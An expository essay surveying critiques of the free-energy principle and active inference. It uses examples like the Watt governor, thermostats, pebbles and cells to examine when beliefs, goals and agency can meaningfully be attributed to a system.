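Millidge and colleagues conclude that the free-energy principle in its general form makes no specific predictions about how a system will behave. One must know a system's dynamics to identify its free energy, so the free energy cannot be used to discover the dynamics. They compare the principle to Noether's theorem in physics, which links each continuous symmetry of a system to a conserved quantity. Physicists have learned a great deal from that theorem because they can use a symmetry to work out what must be conserved. Millidge and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the free-energy principle will be as fruitful.

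They do see a use for it in engineering. A designer can choose a steady-state density and then derive equations of motion that lead to it. They suggest that this could improve the algorithms statisticians use to sample from complicated distributions. Here the designer decides where the system should end up, as the modeller does in active inference.

Friston and colleagues propose empirical tests. Given recordings of a particle and its surroundings, a researcher could compare statistical models to find out whether the fluctuations are smooth and whether the inside and outside lack direct coupling. These tests are worthwhile because they could show that the principle doesn't apply to a given system. But they test only the lemma's conditions. A system that met those conditions would behave the same whether or not anyone described its internal states as beliefs.

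Talk of belief adds something only if it helps predict what the interior does. Suppose someone attaches cooling fins to the left block, so that it loses heat to the room three times as fast. Once the temperatures have settled, the left block's expected temperature is a quarter of the middle block's, with a variance of ¼. When the middle block is at 2 degrees, the right block's most likely temperature is still 1 degree. That temperature used to encode the belief that the left block was at about 1 degree, and now it encodes the belief that the left block is at about half a degree, with less uncertainty.

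The right block's supposed belief has changed, but its response to the middle block still follows the equation d*μ* = (*b* − 2*μ*) d*t* + noise. An animal that came to expect colder surroundings might grow a thicker coat or look for shelter, and a biologist who knew of the new expectation could predict this. An observer who knew the right block's new belief could infer something about the fins on the left block, but nothing about what the right block will do.

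## Descriptions of inference and purpose that fit any system

Calling a metal block's temperature a belief adds nothing to the equation for heat flow. Such a description might be more useful for a machine that appears to pursue a goal. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) applies one to the Watt governor, the spinning-ball device that keeps a steam engine's speed steady.

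### The Watt governor as an active-inference agent

Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a vertical spindle, which the engine turns through a gear. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up. The rising arms move a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. With suitable proportions, the arms settle at the angle where the steam balances the load.

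The engine's half of this loop obeys

*I* d*ω*/d*t* = *k* cos *ψ* − *G*

Here *ω* is the engine's speed, *ψ* the angle of the arms from the vertical, *I* the flywheel's inertia, *G* the load, and *k* a constant that relates the angle to the driving force. The speed is steady when cos *ψ*₀ = *G*/*k*, so if the load is half of *k*, the arms settle at 60 degrees. If the load then rises by 21 per cent, they settle at about 53 degrees and the engine runs 9 per cent slower. Close to the settled angle *ψ*₀, the equation simplifies to

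d*ω*/d*t* = −(*k*/*I*) sin *ψ*₀ (*ψ* − *ψ*₀)

Baltieri and colleagues recover this last equation from a generative model. In the model, the governor observes the angle of its own arms, which is a noisy reading of some hidden state of the engine. The hidden state returns to *ψ*₀ at a rate *α*. If *μ* is the angle that the governor "expects", its free energy near the settled state is, apart from a constant,

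*F* = ½ [ *π*₁ (*ψ* − *μ*)² + *π*₂ *α*² (*μ* − *ψ*₀)² ]

The first term is the error between the observed and expected angles, and the second is the error between the expected angle and *ψ*₀. The weights *π*₁ and *π*₂ are precisions. Perception lowers *F* by changing *μ*, and action lowers it by changing *ψ*.

Baltieri and colleagues then make *α* very large. The expected angle moves to *ψ*₀ almost at once and stays there whatever the arms do, so only action can reduce the error. They set *π*₁ equal to *k*/*I* and the effect of action on the angle equal to sin *ψ*₀, which makes the equation for action the same as the engine's. If they had made *α* close to zero, the expected angle would have followed the arms, leaving no error for action to correct.

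In this description, *ψ*₀ is both the governor's prediction and its preference. Each settled angle corresponds to one speed, so *ψ*₀ also sets a preferred speed. But *ψ*₀ depends on the load, so when the load rises by 21 per cent, the preferred speed falls by 9 per cent. Someone using the governor to keep the speed constant would consider this a defect. The precision *π*₁ is supposed to measure the governor's confidence in its senses, yet doubling the flywheel's inertia halves it, even though the arms are unchanged.

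In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can respond intelligently to its surroundings without representing them. The governor does not measure the speed and then calculate what to do. Baltieri and colleagues agree that it contains no representation, and they call it a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the machine. The noise terms describe an observer's uncertainty, and the large *α* is an observer's assumption. They compare the governor to an electron, which obeys Coulomb's law without calculating its distance from other electrons. They add in a note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

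They still value active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, psychology and neuroscience. Their example shows that rewriting a system's equations as active inference is no evidence that the system has an internal model, particularly when the modeller knows the equations beforehand and can choose the constants to match. It doesn't show that brains lack internal models.

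### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free-energy principle just uses Markov blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. Once we call the governor's arm angle a sensory state and its valve an active state, we can describe the engine as a hidden world that the governor infers.

They also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The governor also illustrates this, because Baltieri's derivation assumes that the valve moves the angle in the right direction. If someone fitted the linkage backwards, the valve would open as the balls rose and the engine would race. The governor works because someone fitted the linkage correctly, and no term in the free energy represents that person.

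Ramstead reads the attack on the principle's scope as a modus tollens, an argument that rejects a claim because something it implies is false. If the principle covers every interesting system, then every interesting system has a Markov blanket. Critics argue that some do not, and conclude that the principle is less general than its supporters say. Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the premise that some interesting systems lack blankets, citing Sakthivadivel's theorem about weak blankets in large systems.

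Even a proof that large systems have strict Markov blankets would answer only the objection that the principle covers too little. The word "trick" suggests a different objection, that it covers too much. If nearly everything has a Markov blanket, we learn very little about a particular system from the fact that it has one.

### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish between being a model and having one. They say that, to an outside observer, the governor *is* a model of its environment because its arm angle corresponds to the engine's speed. A brain that predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions is better described as *having* a model. They think having a model may matter for imagination, voluntary action and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious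 perception.

Their test is whether the hypothesis that a system has a model leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. Suppose a cat is watching a toy that someone drags behind a sofa. If the cat has a model of the toy's movement, she should look at the far end of the sofa before the toy appears, even if the toy has stopped halfway. A cat that only reacts to what she sees would not look there in either case. The same hypothesis about the governor leads to no new predictions, because the active-inference equation and the engine's equation are identical.

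The result of this test depends on what the researcher knows. Someone with a complete physical description of the cat's brain and unlimited time to calculate could predict where she will look without mentioning a model. In practice nobody can do this, so the test is still useful. Seth and colleagues allow that the distinction comes in degrees, and they warn against confusing a scientist's description with what it describes, even when the system has a model.

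### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of belief on prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. For example, an opponent can predict a chess computer's move by taking this "intentional stance" and asking what a rational player who wanted to win would do in its position. Working out what the circuits will do next, which is the physical stance, can also predict the move but is impractical for an opponent. In Dennett's view, a system that people can predict well from the intentional stance really does have beliefs.

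*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after every possible history of inputs and actions. An observer imagines a task for the system, consisting of an environment and a success signal that the system cannot see. If no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once, the observer may describe the system as believing that it lives in that environment and as having that success as its goal.

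An observer can describe any system as a perfectly rational agent in a hopeless situation. In one of the possible environments, called "doom", success never occurs whatever the system does. Every policy there has a success probability of zero, so all policies are equally good.

That description is compatible with any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the system will do. A stricter requirement could be that the system's policy is the *only* best policy for the task, so that anyone who knew the task could work out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a task exists exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning that its history always determines its next action.

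To prove this for a deterministic system, they construct a task from the system's own policy. At every step the environment supplies a random input and a three-in-four chance of success. If the system ever acts differently from how its actual policy would have acted, success becomes impossible from then on. The actual policy never triggers this, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A policy that departs from it at the third action gets only three chances of success, so it has a probability of (¼)³, or 1 in 64, of never succeeding. The inputs are random so that the environment tests the system in every situation. No step guarantees success, because after a guaranteed success the system could do anything without affecting the result.

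A policy that involves chance is never the only best one. If a system tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always chose left and if it always chose right, so at least one of those two policies does at least as well as the coin toss.

In this construction, a system's goal is to do exactly what it does. On this test, a clock's goal is to tick as it ticks, and a stone that obeys deterministic laws has the goal of lying as it lies. A person whose choices include some real randomness has no goal that uniquely picks out their behaviour. The test therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones rather than agents from everything else.

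McGregor and colleagues do not recommend describing anything this way. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* says that such a description will rarely if ever be fruitful, and that the theory cannot yet determine which of the descriptions that fit are better or more natural. The paper suggests that the answer may lie in limits on memory and computation.

An old puzzle about an absent-minded driver shows how such limits can help. A driver with no memory wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If she turns off at each exit with probability *p*, her chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. This random policy is the only optimal one among policies that use no memory. The task therefore picks out random behaviour through an ordinary aim that was not copied from the behaviour. However, the description stops being accurate once the driver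 passes the first exit. If she acted on an up-to-date belief about her position, she would take the next exit for certain, but she still leaves it to chance.

Without limits of this kind, an observer can always update a description that fits a system now so that it will fit later. The update accounts for what the system has sensed and done, and assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose a castaway lights fires so that at least one passing ship will see her, but she cannot tell whether any has. She does best to act as if none has, because if one has, her further actions make no difference. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her actions would say she thinks no ship has seen her, even if one probably has. In this framework, the beliefs that an observer attributes to a system depend on the goal.

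Active inference removes Hohwy's ambiguity between expecting and wanting by merging the two, but McGregor and colleagues leave it in place.

### Beliefs that have to stay consistent

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider only beliefs, but they examine the system's internal states and set a stricter requirement. An interpretation consists of a model of how hidden facts produce the system's inputs and a belief for each internal state. It is consistent if every input that the model allows moves the system to a state whose belief is the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

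One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input, like a football scoreboard that shows only the home team's lead. Suppose the stronger team scores each goal with probability two thirds. Each home goal then doubles the odds that the home team is stronger, and each away goal halves them. If a lead of 0 stands for even odds, a lead of 3 stands for 8 to 1. When the away team scores, the lead falls to 2, which stands for 4 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires. An observer can therefore consistently interpret the scoreboard as inferring which team is stronger.

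The requirement does rule out some interpretations. If the display could not go above 3, a fourth home goal would leave it unchanged when the odds should rise to 16 to 1, and this interpretation would fail. But a working scoreboard fits more than one interpretation. If the stronger team instead scores each goal with a probability of three quarters, a lead of 3 stands for 27 to 1, and this interpretation fits equally well. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's workings cannot settle which interpretation is correct, but they leave open whether a designer's intentions or an evolutionary history could. If a designer's intentions do settle it, the scoreboard infers nothing about the teams' strength, because its makers only wanted it to show the score.

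Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, with a single hypothesis and a belief that never changes. A machine with finitely many states can have a nontrivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If noise could take it from any state to any other whatever the input, each state would have to represent the result of every possible update, so all the states would represent the same belief.

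This is awkward for the free-energy principle, whose equations usually include noise. A random disturbance can move the right-hand metal block from any temperature to any other, so if the finite result also holds for continuous quantities, the block has only the trivial interpretation. Free-energy theorists can reply that they claim only approximate inference. Virgo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the principle can be expressed using a different consistency requirement.

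The temperature of a noise-free block would change at the rate *b* − 2*μ*, which equals −*μ* + (*b* − *μ*). An observer can treat the first term as a forecast that some hidden quantity will fade, and the second as a correction towards the latest reading. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track hidden quantities from noisy measurements, has the same form. Consistency therefore constrains interpretations, but a noise-free piece of metal could satisfy it.

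The two approaches also differ in whether a belief must match the environment. Biehl and Virgo (2022) note in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* that in the free-energy literature, the system's model comes from the dynamics of its actual environment and so cannot differ from it. This is how free-energy theorists arrive at a single privileged belief. A consistent interpretation depends only on the system's internal workings. If a child presses the scoreboard's buttons at random, the scoreboard's "belief" about the teams is still consistent, but it has nothing to do with them. Similarly, attaching cooling fins to the left-hand block would not change the right-hand block's belief, though that belief might no longer be accurate. Under a consistent interpretation, the gambler who is sure that red is due can also have a false belief, which the exact reading of the free energy lemma did not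 allow.

Biehl and Virgo extend the approach to goals by requiring the system to take the best action given its belief and a reward. Suppose the scoreboard has a lamp that lights whenever the home team leads. An observer can interpret the scoreboard as an agent that earns a reward for naming the stronger team. But the reward exists only in the interpretation, and an observer may also choose a reward that is the same whatever happens, which makes every action optimal, as in the doom environment.

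Any system that regulates something can be interpreted as having beliefs. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more, whether it regulates its surroundings or its own internal state. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) gives a similar result in control theory. An autonomous system that has an internal model in the control engineer's sense can also be interpreted as a Bayesian filter. Both results assume something more specific than persistence, but they establish only that a suitable interpretation exists, not that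 it helps anyone predict the system.

### Where the triviality comes from

Suppose that rust has stiffened the joints of a governor at a mill, and an engine that should turn 60 times a minute settles at 72. An observer who is free to choose both beliefs and goals can describe the governor in several ways. It might have a goal of 60 and a false belief that the engine needs more steam than it does. It might have a goal of 72 and true beliefs, or the goal of moving exactly as it moves. Any as-if account allows multiple descriptions like these unless something restricts the choice, so the problem does not come from Markov blankets or free energy. It affects descriptions of people as much as descriptions of governors. Some of the descriptions predict far more than others, so they aren't all worthless, but an observer needs a way to rank them.

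The free-energy principle avoids the surplus by fixing both the belief and the goal. On the exact reading of the lemma, the belief is by definition the correct posterior, and by step 5 the preferred states are the ones the system is usually in. This makes the principle trivial in a different way, related to the charge of tautology. If the rusty governor meets the principle's conditions, it prefers 72 turns a minute and has no false beliefs. But the miller knows that the engine is running too fast, and needs a description in which the governor can fail. The governor's goal is close to the one in McGregor's construction, where a system's goal is to do what it does anyway. McGregor and colleagues take the construction to show that a description can fit the behaviour without being a good one, whereas step 5 treats much the same goal as the system's own preference.

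## How the principle separates stones, thermostats and organisms

Most free-energy theorists don't want to credit people and pebbles with goals in the same sense, so they usually grade systems. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues sort things into kinds according to which of their states affect which others. Other defenders of the principle add conditions about planning or self-repair.

*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) presents the principle as a general description of things that meet a particular definition. The principle itself separates a stone from an organism only if the condition that distinguishes them follows from that definition. Otherwise, the distinction depends on an added condition.

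### Active states in a warm stone

Inert particles, unlike active ones, have no active states. Friston and colleagues hold that nobody outside an inert particle could ever observe whether its interior minimizes free energy, and they give the interior of a black hole as an example. Claims about mind can therefore concern only active particles, and they say this "precludes any form of panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind.

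A stone warmed by the sun all day heats the evening air. Its surface can't be an active state, because the air affects it directly, but a layer just below the surface can be. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) suggest treating a pebble's surface molecules as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states, and the rest as internal states. The active layer affects the air through the surface. Friston's cell is arranged similarly, with its active filaments under the membrane.

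The interior of an inert particle influences nothing outside itself. If the surface counts as the sensory states, a warm stone can't be inert, because its core heats the surface and, through it, the air. The definition therefore excludes only things whose insides don't affect their surroundings, and very few things are like that.

The definition of an active state refers only to influence, so heat leaking out of a stone fits it, even though an animal does seem to do something that a stone doesn't. Van Es and Kirchhoff add that a pebble's mass affects the water and pebbles around it.

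In his 2019 monograph, Friston distinguished active from inert things differently, by their "information length", which is roughly how much a thing's internal states vary. Van Es and Kirchhoff accept, for the sake of argument, that a single pebble has a low information length. But the many pebbles on a shingle beach warm up and shift in different ways, and van Es and Kirchhoff suggest that a sufficiently complex nonliving system might score about as high as a bacterium.

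Whether a stone has an active layer also depends on the modeller's choices. A geologist who records only where the stone lies has no temperatures to sort into groups, and so finds no active layer. Once someone has chosen the variables and the partition, the distinction between active and inert follows from the principle's definitions, which class both a warm stone and a cat as active.

### Noise-free particles and expected free energy

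The second distinction is that random fluctuations act on the sensory, active and internal states of a dissipative particle, but not on those of a conservative one. Since fluctuations average out in large objects, a pebble qualifies as conservative more easily than a bacterium does.

Conservative particles matter because Friston and colleagues derive purposeful-looking behaviour from the absence of noise. Let *α* stand for the joint history of a particle's active and internal states, *s* for the history of its sensory states and *η* for that of the external states. E[ ] is an average over the sensory and external histories that can accompany *α*. The rules of probability give

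−ln *p*(*α*) = E[ −ln *p*(*η*, *s*) + ln *p*(*η* | *α*) ] + E[ −ln *p*(*α* | *η*, *s*) ] − E[ −ln *p*(*s* | *η*, *α*) ]

The second average measures how uncertain the particle's behaviour remains once one knows its sensations and surroundings. The third measures how uncertain its sensations remain once one knows its surroundings and behaviour. Without noise neither leaves any uncertainty, so the two terms cancel. The sensory history also settles the behaviour, so *α* adds nothing to what *s* reveals about *η*. What remains is

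−ln *p*(*α*) = E[ −ln *p*(*s*) ] − E[ ln *p*(*η* | *s*, *α*) − ln *p*(*η* | *α*) ]

The first term is the average surprisal of the sensations that go with the behaviour, which Friston and colleagues treat as expected cost. The second is the expected information gain, or how much those sensations reveal about the surroundings beyond what the behaviour already reveals. Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected free energy. The most likely behaviour has the lowest surprisal and therefore the lowest expected free energy, so the particle looks as if it prefers familiar sensations and seeks information.

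A greenhouse heater with an outdoor sensor shows how little this requires. Suppose 60 per cent of nights are mild, 30 per cent cool and 10 per cent frosty. The sensor always reads correctly, and the heater runs on cool and frosty nights.

| | Surprisal of the behaviour | Expected cost | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Heater on | 0.92 | 1.48 | 0.56 |

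When the heater is on, the night could be cool or frosty, and the sensor reading shows which, giving the gain of 0.56 nats. In both rows the cost minus the gain equals the surprisal, as the derivation requires, but the heater does not compare the two. Being off has the lower expected free energy only because most nights are mild, and the heater still comes on when a night is frosty.

A defender could say that the probabilities should take account of tonight's weather. If there is frost, the heater is certain to come on, so its coming on has zero surprisal. This removes the apparent lapse, but it also leaves no alternative that the heater could be said to have rejected.

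Expected free energy can also be split into risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the sensations that go with a behaviour depart from the particle's usual ones. Ambiguity, the third average in the first equation, is how uncertain the particle's sensations would be even if it knew the state of the world. An animal that sees badly at dusk faces more ambiguity then than at noon, so if it minimizes ambiguity, it will prefer to forage at noon. A noise-free particle has no such reason to prefer one course of action, because its surroundings and behaviour determine its sensations exactly, which makes ambiguity the same for every course of action. For the heater, ambiguity is zero. For quantities that vary continuously, the surprisal of a noise-free value has no finite limit, so Friston and colleagues divide the range into many points and obtain a constant.

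They acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for conservative particles, and say that modellers keep it so that simulated agents will seek out unambiguous situations. In one of their simulations, an agent looks at a picture of a face and must work out whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. Before each of eight eye movements, the program calculates the expected free energy of looking at different places and chooses the place where it is lowest. The modellers removed the agent's preferences, so it looks wherever it expects to learn most.

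That program compares possible actions and the heater does not, yet the equation for expected free energy describes both. It also describes the warm stone if noise in the stone is negligible. The equation follows from the principle's definitions and the assumption of no noise, so it doesn't require a mechanism that calculates expected free energy and acts on the result.

### Strange particles and the fish

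The third distinction comes closest to agency. In a strange particle, active states do not influence internal states directly, so an action affects the internal states only through its effects on the sensory states. The particle must also be conservative, and its internal history must encode a belief in the sense of the free energy lemma.

In an ordinary particle, the interior encodes the posterior *p*(*η* | *s*, *a*), a belief about the external states that takes the particle's actions as given. In a strange particle, the interior depends only on the sensory states, so it encodes *p*(*η*, *a* | *s*). This treats actions, like external states, as hidden causes of sensation, so only strange particles have beliefs about their own actions.

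Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish that an observer sees hunting for bits of food. They suggest that the fish itself believes it moves through the water in a fortunate way that brings food to its mouth. It doesn't know that it is the one swimming, although they allow that it could learn to connect its internal signals with what happens next.

This condition excludes the stone. Heat flows both ways between neighbouring layers, so any layer that warms the core is also affected by it, but under the partition the core cannot affect the sensory layer. The core therefore has to exchange heat with the active layer, which makes the stone an ordinary particle.

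However, an old-fashioned thermostat passes. As the room cools, a strip of two metals bends and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The strip's temperature can serve as the sensory state, its bend as the internal state and the heater as the active state. The heater straightens the strip only indirectly, by warming the room, which then warms the strip. If noise is negligible, the thermostat is a strange particle with beliefs about whether the heating is on. Friston and colleagues mention thermostats as a case of sentience that can be "so elemental as to be trivial", and say that the strength of a thing's sentience depends partly on how an observer makes sense of it.

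The lemma does not allow for error, as with the gambler at the roulette wheel. A conservative particle's sensory history determines its actions, so its beliefs about them are always true. People can be wrong about their own actions, as when players at a Ouija board push the pointer and sincerely deny it. The fish's ignorance that it is swimming is likewise part of the story Friston and colleagues tell about it, since the posterior over its tail movements contains no error.

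Whether an animal counts as strange depends on how the modeller partitions its states. When a brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy, known as an efference copy, to other parts of the brain. Friston and colleagues see this as a parallel to beliefs about action. But if the modeller counts the motor neurons as active states, the copy is a direct influence of active states on internal ones, and the animal is not strange. If the modeller counts only the muscles as active, the animal may be strange.

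*Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (Da Costa and Sandved-Smith, 2024) obtains a higher kind of particle by removing one more influence. It divides the internal states of a strange particle into a higher and a lower group. The higher group influences the lower one directly, but the lower group can influence the higher one only through the blanket. The higher group therefore has to infer the lower group's state, which gives it beliefs about beliefs. The paper's example is a person who suddenly can't taste coffee, reflects on what might be wrong with her and acts on it.

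A heating system can have this structure too. Suppose a slow thermometer follows the season and adjusts the setting of a fast one, which controls the switch. The fast thermometer affects the slow one only through the room. If the remaining conditions hold, the slow thermometer has beliefs about the fast one's beliefs. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) builds on this idea to give a mathematical counterpart of the sense of agency, which it distinguishes from agency itself. The distinction is sensible, but it means the new kinds don't settle which particles are agents.

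"Strange" therefore refers to a wiring pattern in which a system's output returns to it only through the world. Many feedback controllers have this pattern, but stones do not. If a system has it, the beliefs about action follow from the principle's definitions, but the principle doesn't imply that any organism has it.

### Pendulums and riverbanks

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2018) grade systems by what they can do about their situation. Their first example is two pendulums hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum shakes the beam slightly, and eventually the two swing in step. The paper treats the beam as a Markov blanket. The position of one pendulum is then evidence about the position of the other, so an observer can describe each as inferring the other. The paper calls this "mere active inference" and warns against concluding that the pendulums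 are autonomous. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), which defends the same distinction, says that mere active inference is "only a description".

In adaptive active inference, by contrast, a system chooses between possible actions by the free energy it expects from each. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine an animal that can't swim standing on a riverbank. It can't learn about drowning by trying it, so it needs some expectation of what would happen if it went in. Natural selection can supply one, because the descendants of cautious animals come to expect that creatures like them are not found in water. A pendulum that could choose this way would jump from beam to beam, looking for tiny movements caused by another pendulum.

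They draw the odd conclusion that an adaptive system's final aim is a world so predictable that mere active inference is enough. Such a world is another version of the dark room. They cite the sea squirt, which finds a place to attach itself and then digests its own brain. They suggest that humans haven't reached that state because other people keep upsetting our predictions.

Kirchhoff and colleagues explain the pendulum's limits by saying that its future depends only on its present state. But in the principle's equations, any system's next change depends on its present state and noise. An animal's memories and plans are part of its present state. If an observer leaves out the hidden part of a system's state, its history will seem to matter, but this is true of stones too. A stone from a fire and a stone from a sunny wall can briefly have the same surface temperature, but the one from the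 fire will stay warm longer because its core is hotter. The animal on the riverbank differs from both stones because something in its present state stands for the result of an action it has not taken.

It is unclear whether a bacterium meets this standard. *The Problem of Meaning* describes a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an agent learned chemotaxis, the way bacteria move towards food, by minimizing expected free energy. A simpler rule is enough for real bacteria such as *E. coli*. They keep swimming while conditions improve and tumble sooner into a random new direction when conditions worsen. The simulation shows that a planner can behave like a bacterium, but it is not evidence that bacteria plan. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) reserves the word "cognition" for creatures that can detach from the present and consider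 what would happen if things were different.

An obstacle can show how a dog differs from a bacterium. A dog that knows the garden may run away from a bone behind a fence to reach the gate. A bacterium that has followed a trail of sugar into a dead end will leave only if its random tumbles take it out. The dog's detour is hard to predict without supposing that the dog expects the gate to lead to the bone.

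Adaptive active inference is an addition to the principle. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' account, the pendulums have a Markov blanket and minimize free energy but don't select among actions, so a system can have a blanket without selecting among actions.

### Temporal depth

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose to grade how goal-directed systems are by the temporal depth of their generative models, meaning how far the models reach into the past and future. They start from the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between processes that merely run to an end, such as cooling, behaviour that follows a program, and deliberate action. Mayr's example of deliberate action is a hunt in which some lionesses attack their prey while others cut off its escape.

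Beni and Friston's example at the shallow end is a cup of tea that cools to room temperature. They allow that it has a goal in a very basic sense, because one can model the cooling as negative feedback. Their example at the deep end is a person who adds cold milk to her tea because she expects it to scald her otherwise. The scald is her expected cost, and a cautious sip would give her information. They say that people, unlike the weather, can have goals in this fuller sense.

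The measure gives a sensible result for evolution. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, which look planned, but it acts only on differences in survival and reproduction that have already occurred. Beni and Friston therefore deny that natural selection has the kind of agency people have.

The depth of a system's generative model is harder to define. In the path-based version of the principle, the model is a probability distribution over whole trajectories, and the modeller decides how long they are. The most likely trajectory of a cup of tea can therefore extend to the following morning. The tea counts as shallow only if depth means how far ahead its *internal states* represent the results of different possible actions. Beni and Friston call their measure operational, but they illustrate it with examples and give no procedure for finding the depth of a particular system's model.

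They also identify planners with strange particles, but a thermostat is a strange particle that doesn't look ahead at all. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues say that they have been "deliberately vague" about how far ahead expected free energy applies, and they mention chemotaxis as a case with a short horizon. So a strange particle need not have much temporal depth.

Free-energy theorists also disagree about single cells. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that a biological system must have a generative model with temporal depth. Beni and Friston list a single cell among the systems that may lack advanced agency because they lack such depth. Friston co-wrote both papers. He may have changed his mind, or the two papers may require different amounts of depth, but the same equations were available for both and did not settle the question. The principle doesn't supply temporal depth, which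 is a further requirement on what a model represents.

### The pebble problem

Other proposals distinguish organisms by how they maintain themselves. Van Es and Kirchhoff's "pebble challenge" is that if the mathematics applies equally to pebbles and organisms, it seems to reveal nothing specific about life. In an early reply from 2007, Friston and Stephan argued that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment and stays far from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff agree about the stone but point out that some nonliving systems also stay far from equilibrium.

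Their own answer comes from enactivism, a school of thought that explains minds through the self-maintenance of living bodies. Enactivists call a system autonomous if it is operationally closed and precarious. It is operationally closed if each of its processes enables at least one other process in the system and depends on at least one other. It is precarious if these processes would stop without this support.

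A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and the nutrients that enter keep the metabolism going. For a pebble, van Es and Kirchhoff consider four processes: the flow of water, the presence of harder material, the transport of the pebble and its abrasion. The water moves the pebble, and the movement wears it down, but the abrasion doesn't keep the water flowing, so the influences don't form a loop.

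This separates pebbles from cells, but it may not separate living things from all nonliving ones. In a candle flame, heat melts and vaporizes the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat. Each process depends on another and would stop without it, so the flame seems to meet both conditions.

van Es and Kirchhoff then try to express autonomy in the language of the principle. They give each process its own Markov blanket and put a larger one around the whole network. *The Problem of Meaning* states the link between processes more exactly: A enables B when A's active states cause the sensory states that B needs to stay viable. A stone arch suggests that this translation loses something. Each stone pushes on the next and so keeps it under the pressure that holds it in place. By the translated condition the stones enable one another, yet an arch doesn't make or repair its stones.

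van Es and Kirchhoff find further problems themselves. Two systems can be tightly coupled and disrupt each other, and a measure of coupling alone would not distinguish this from mutual support. Their translation also implies that if any one process fails, the processes that depend on it will fail in turn until nothing remains. This is realistic for an arch but less so for an organism, which often has a substitute for a failed part. They conclude that the principle can emulate "a limited version of autonomy" and call for simulations.

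*The Problem of Meaning* also replies to the objection, which Nave shares, that organisms have no fixed steady state. It suggests that models of systems that never settle for long into one pattern might capture how organisms change, but grants that nobody seems to have built such models yet. Self-production is therefore a condition that enactivists add to the principle, and so far the principle's defenders can express only part of that condition in its terms.

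### Organization before blankets

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) start with how a system produces itself, and treat Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools to apply afterwards. They argue that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a probabilistic steady state, but that this description can't show which of them produce their own boundaries.

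They also think that persisting or returning to a preferred state is too weak a test of goal-directedness, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all pass it. These systems differ in where the standard for their success or failure comes from. A thermostat's standard comes from its designer and user, while a cell's comes from its own organization, because its parts help maintain the system that keeps them working.

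Their account relies on the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process, as an enzyme channels a reaction. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the constraints it depends on, while matter and energy pass through it.
- Goal-directedness: its activity favours its own viability.
- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of possible futures.
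- Open-endedness: it can rebuild its own sensors, effectors and norms, and so change what its future viability consists in.

The flame fails the first condition because it depends on a wick that it does not make. A cell makes the enzymes it uses, and because they wear out, it has to make replacements while the old ones still work. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that self-production of this kind, spread over time, already contains a primitive form of anticipation. That seems fair if "anticipation" means preparing for what will happen. But the cell can replace its enzymes without representing any alternative, so this is much less than the dog at the fence needs. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't present their conditions as stages that every system goes through, and they accept that an autonomous system may not be an agent.

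This approach supplies the distinction that step 5 of the argument lacked, between what is usual for an organism and what is good for it. If the standard is viability, a long fever is bad for a patient when it damages the processes that keep them alive, even if it has become their usual state. But goals then belong only to things that maintain themselves. A heat-seeking missile makes none of its parts and destroys itself when it succeeds, so it would have no goals by this standard. A pilot who wants to escape should still predict that it will turn towards the engine. A system's organization may explain for whom an outcome is good or bad, but we can often predict what the system will pursue without knowing that.

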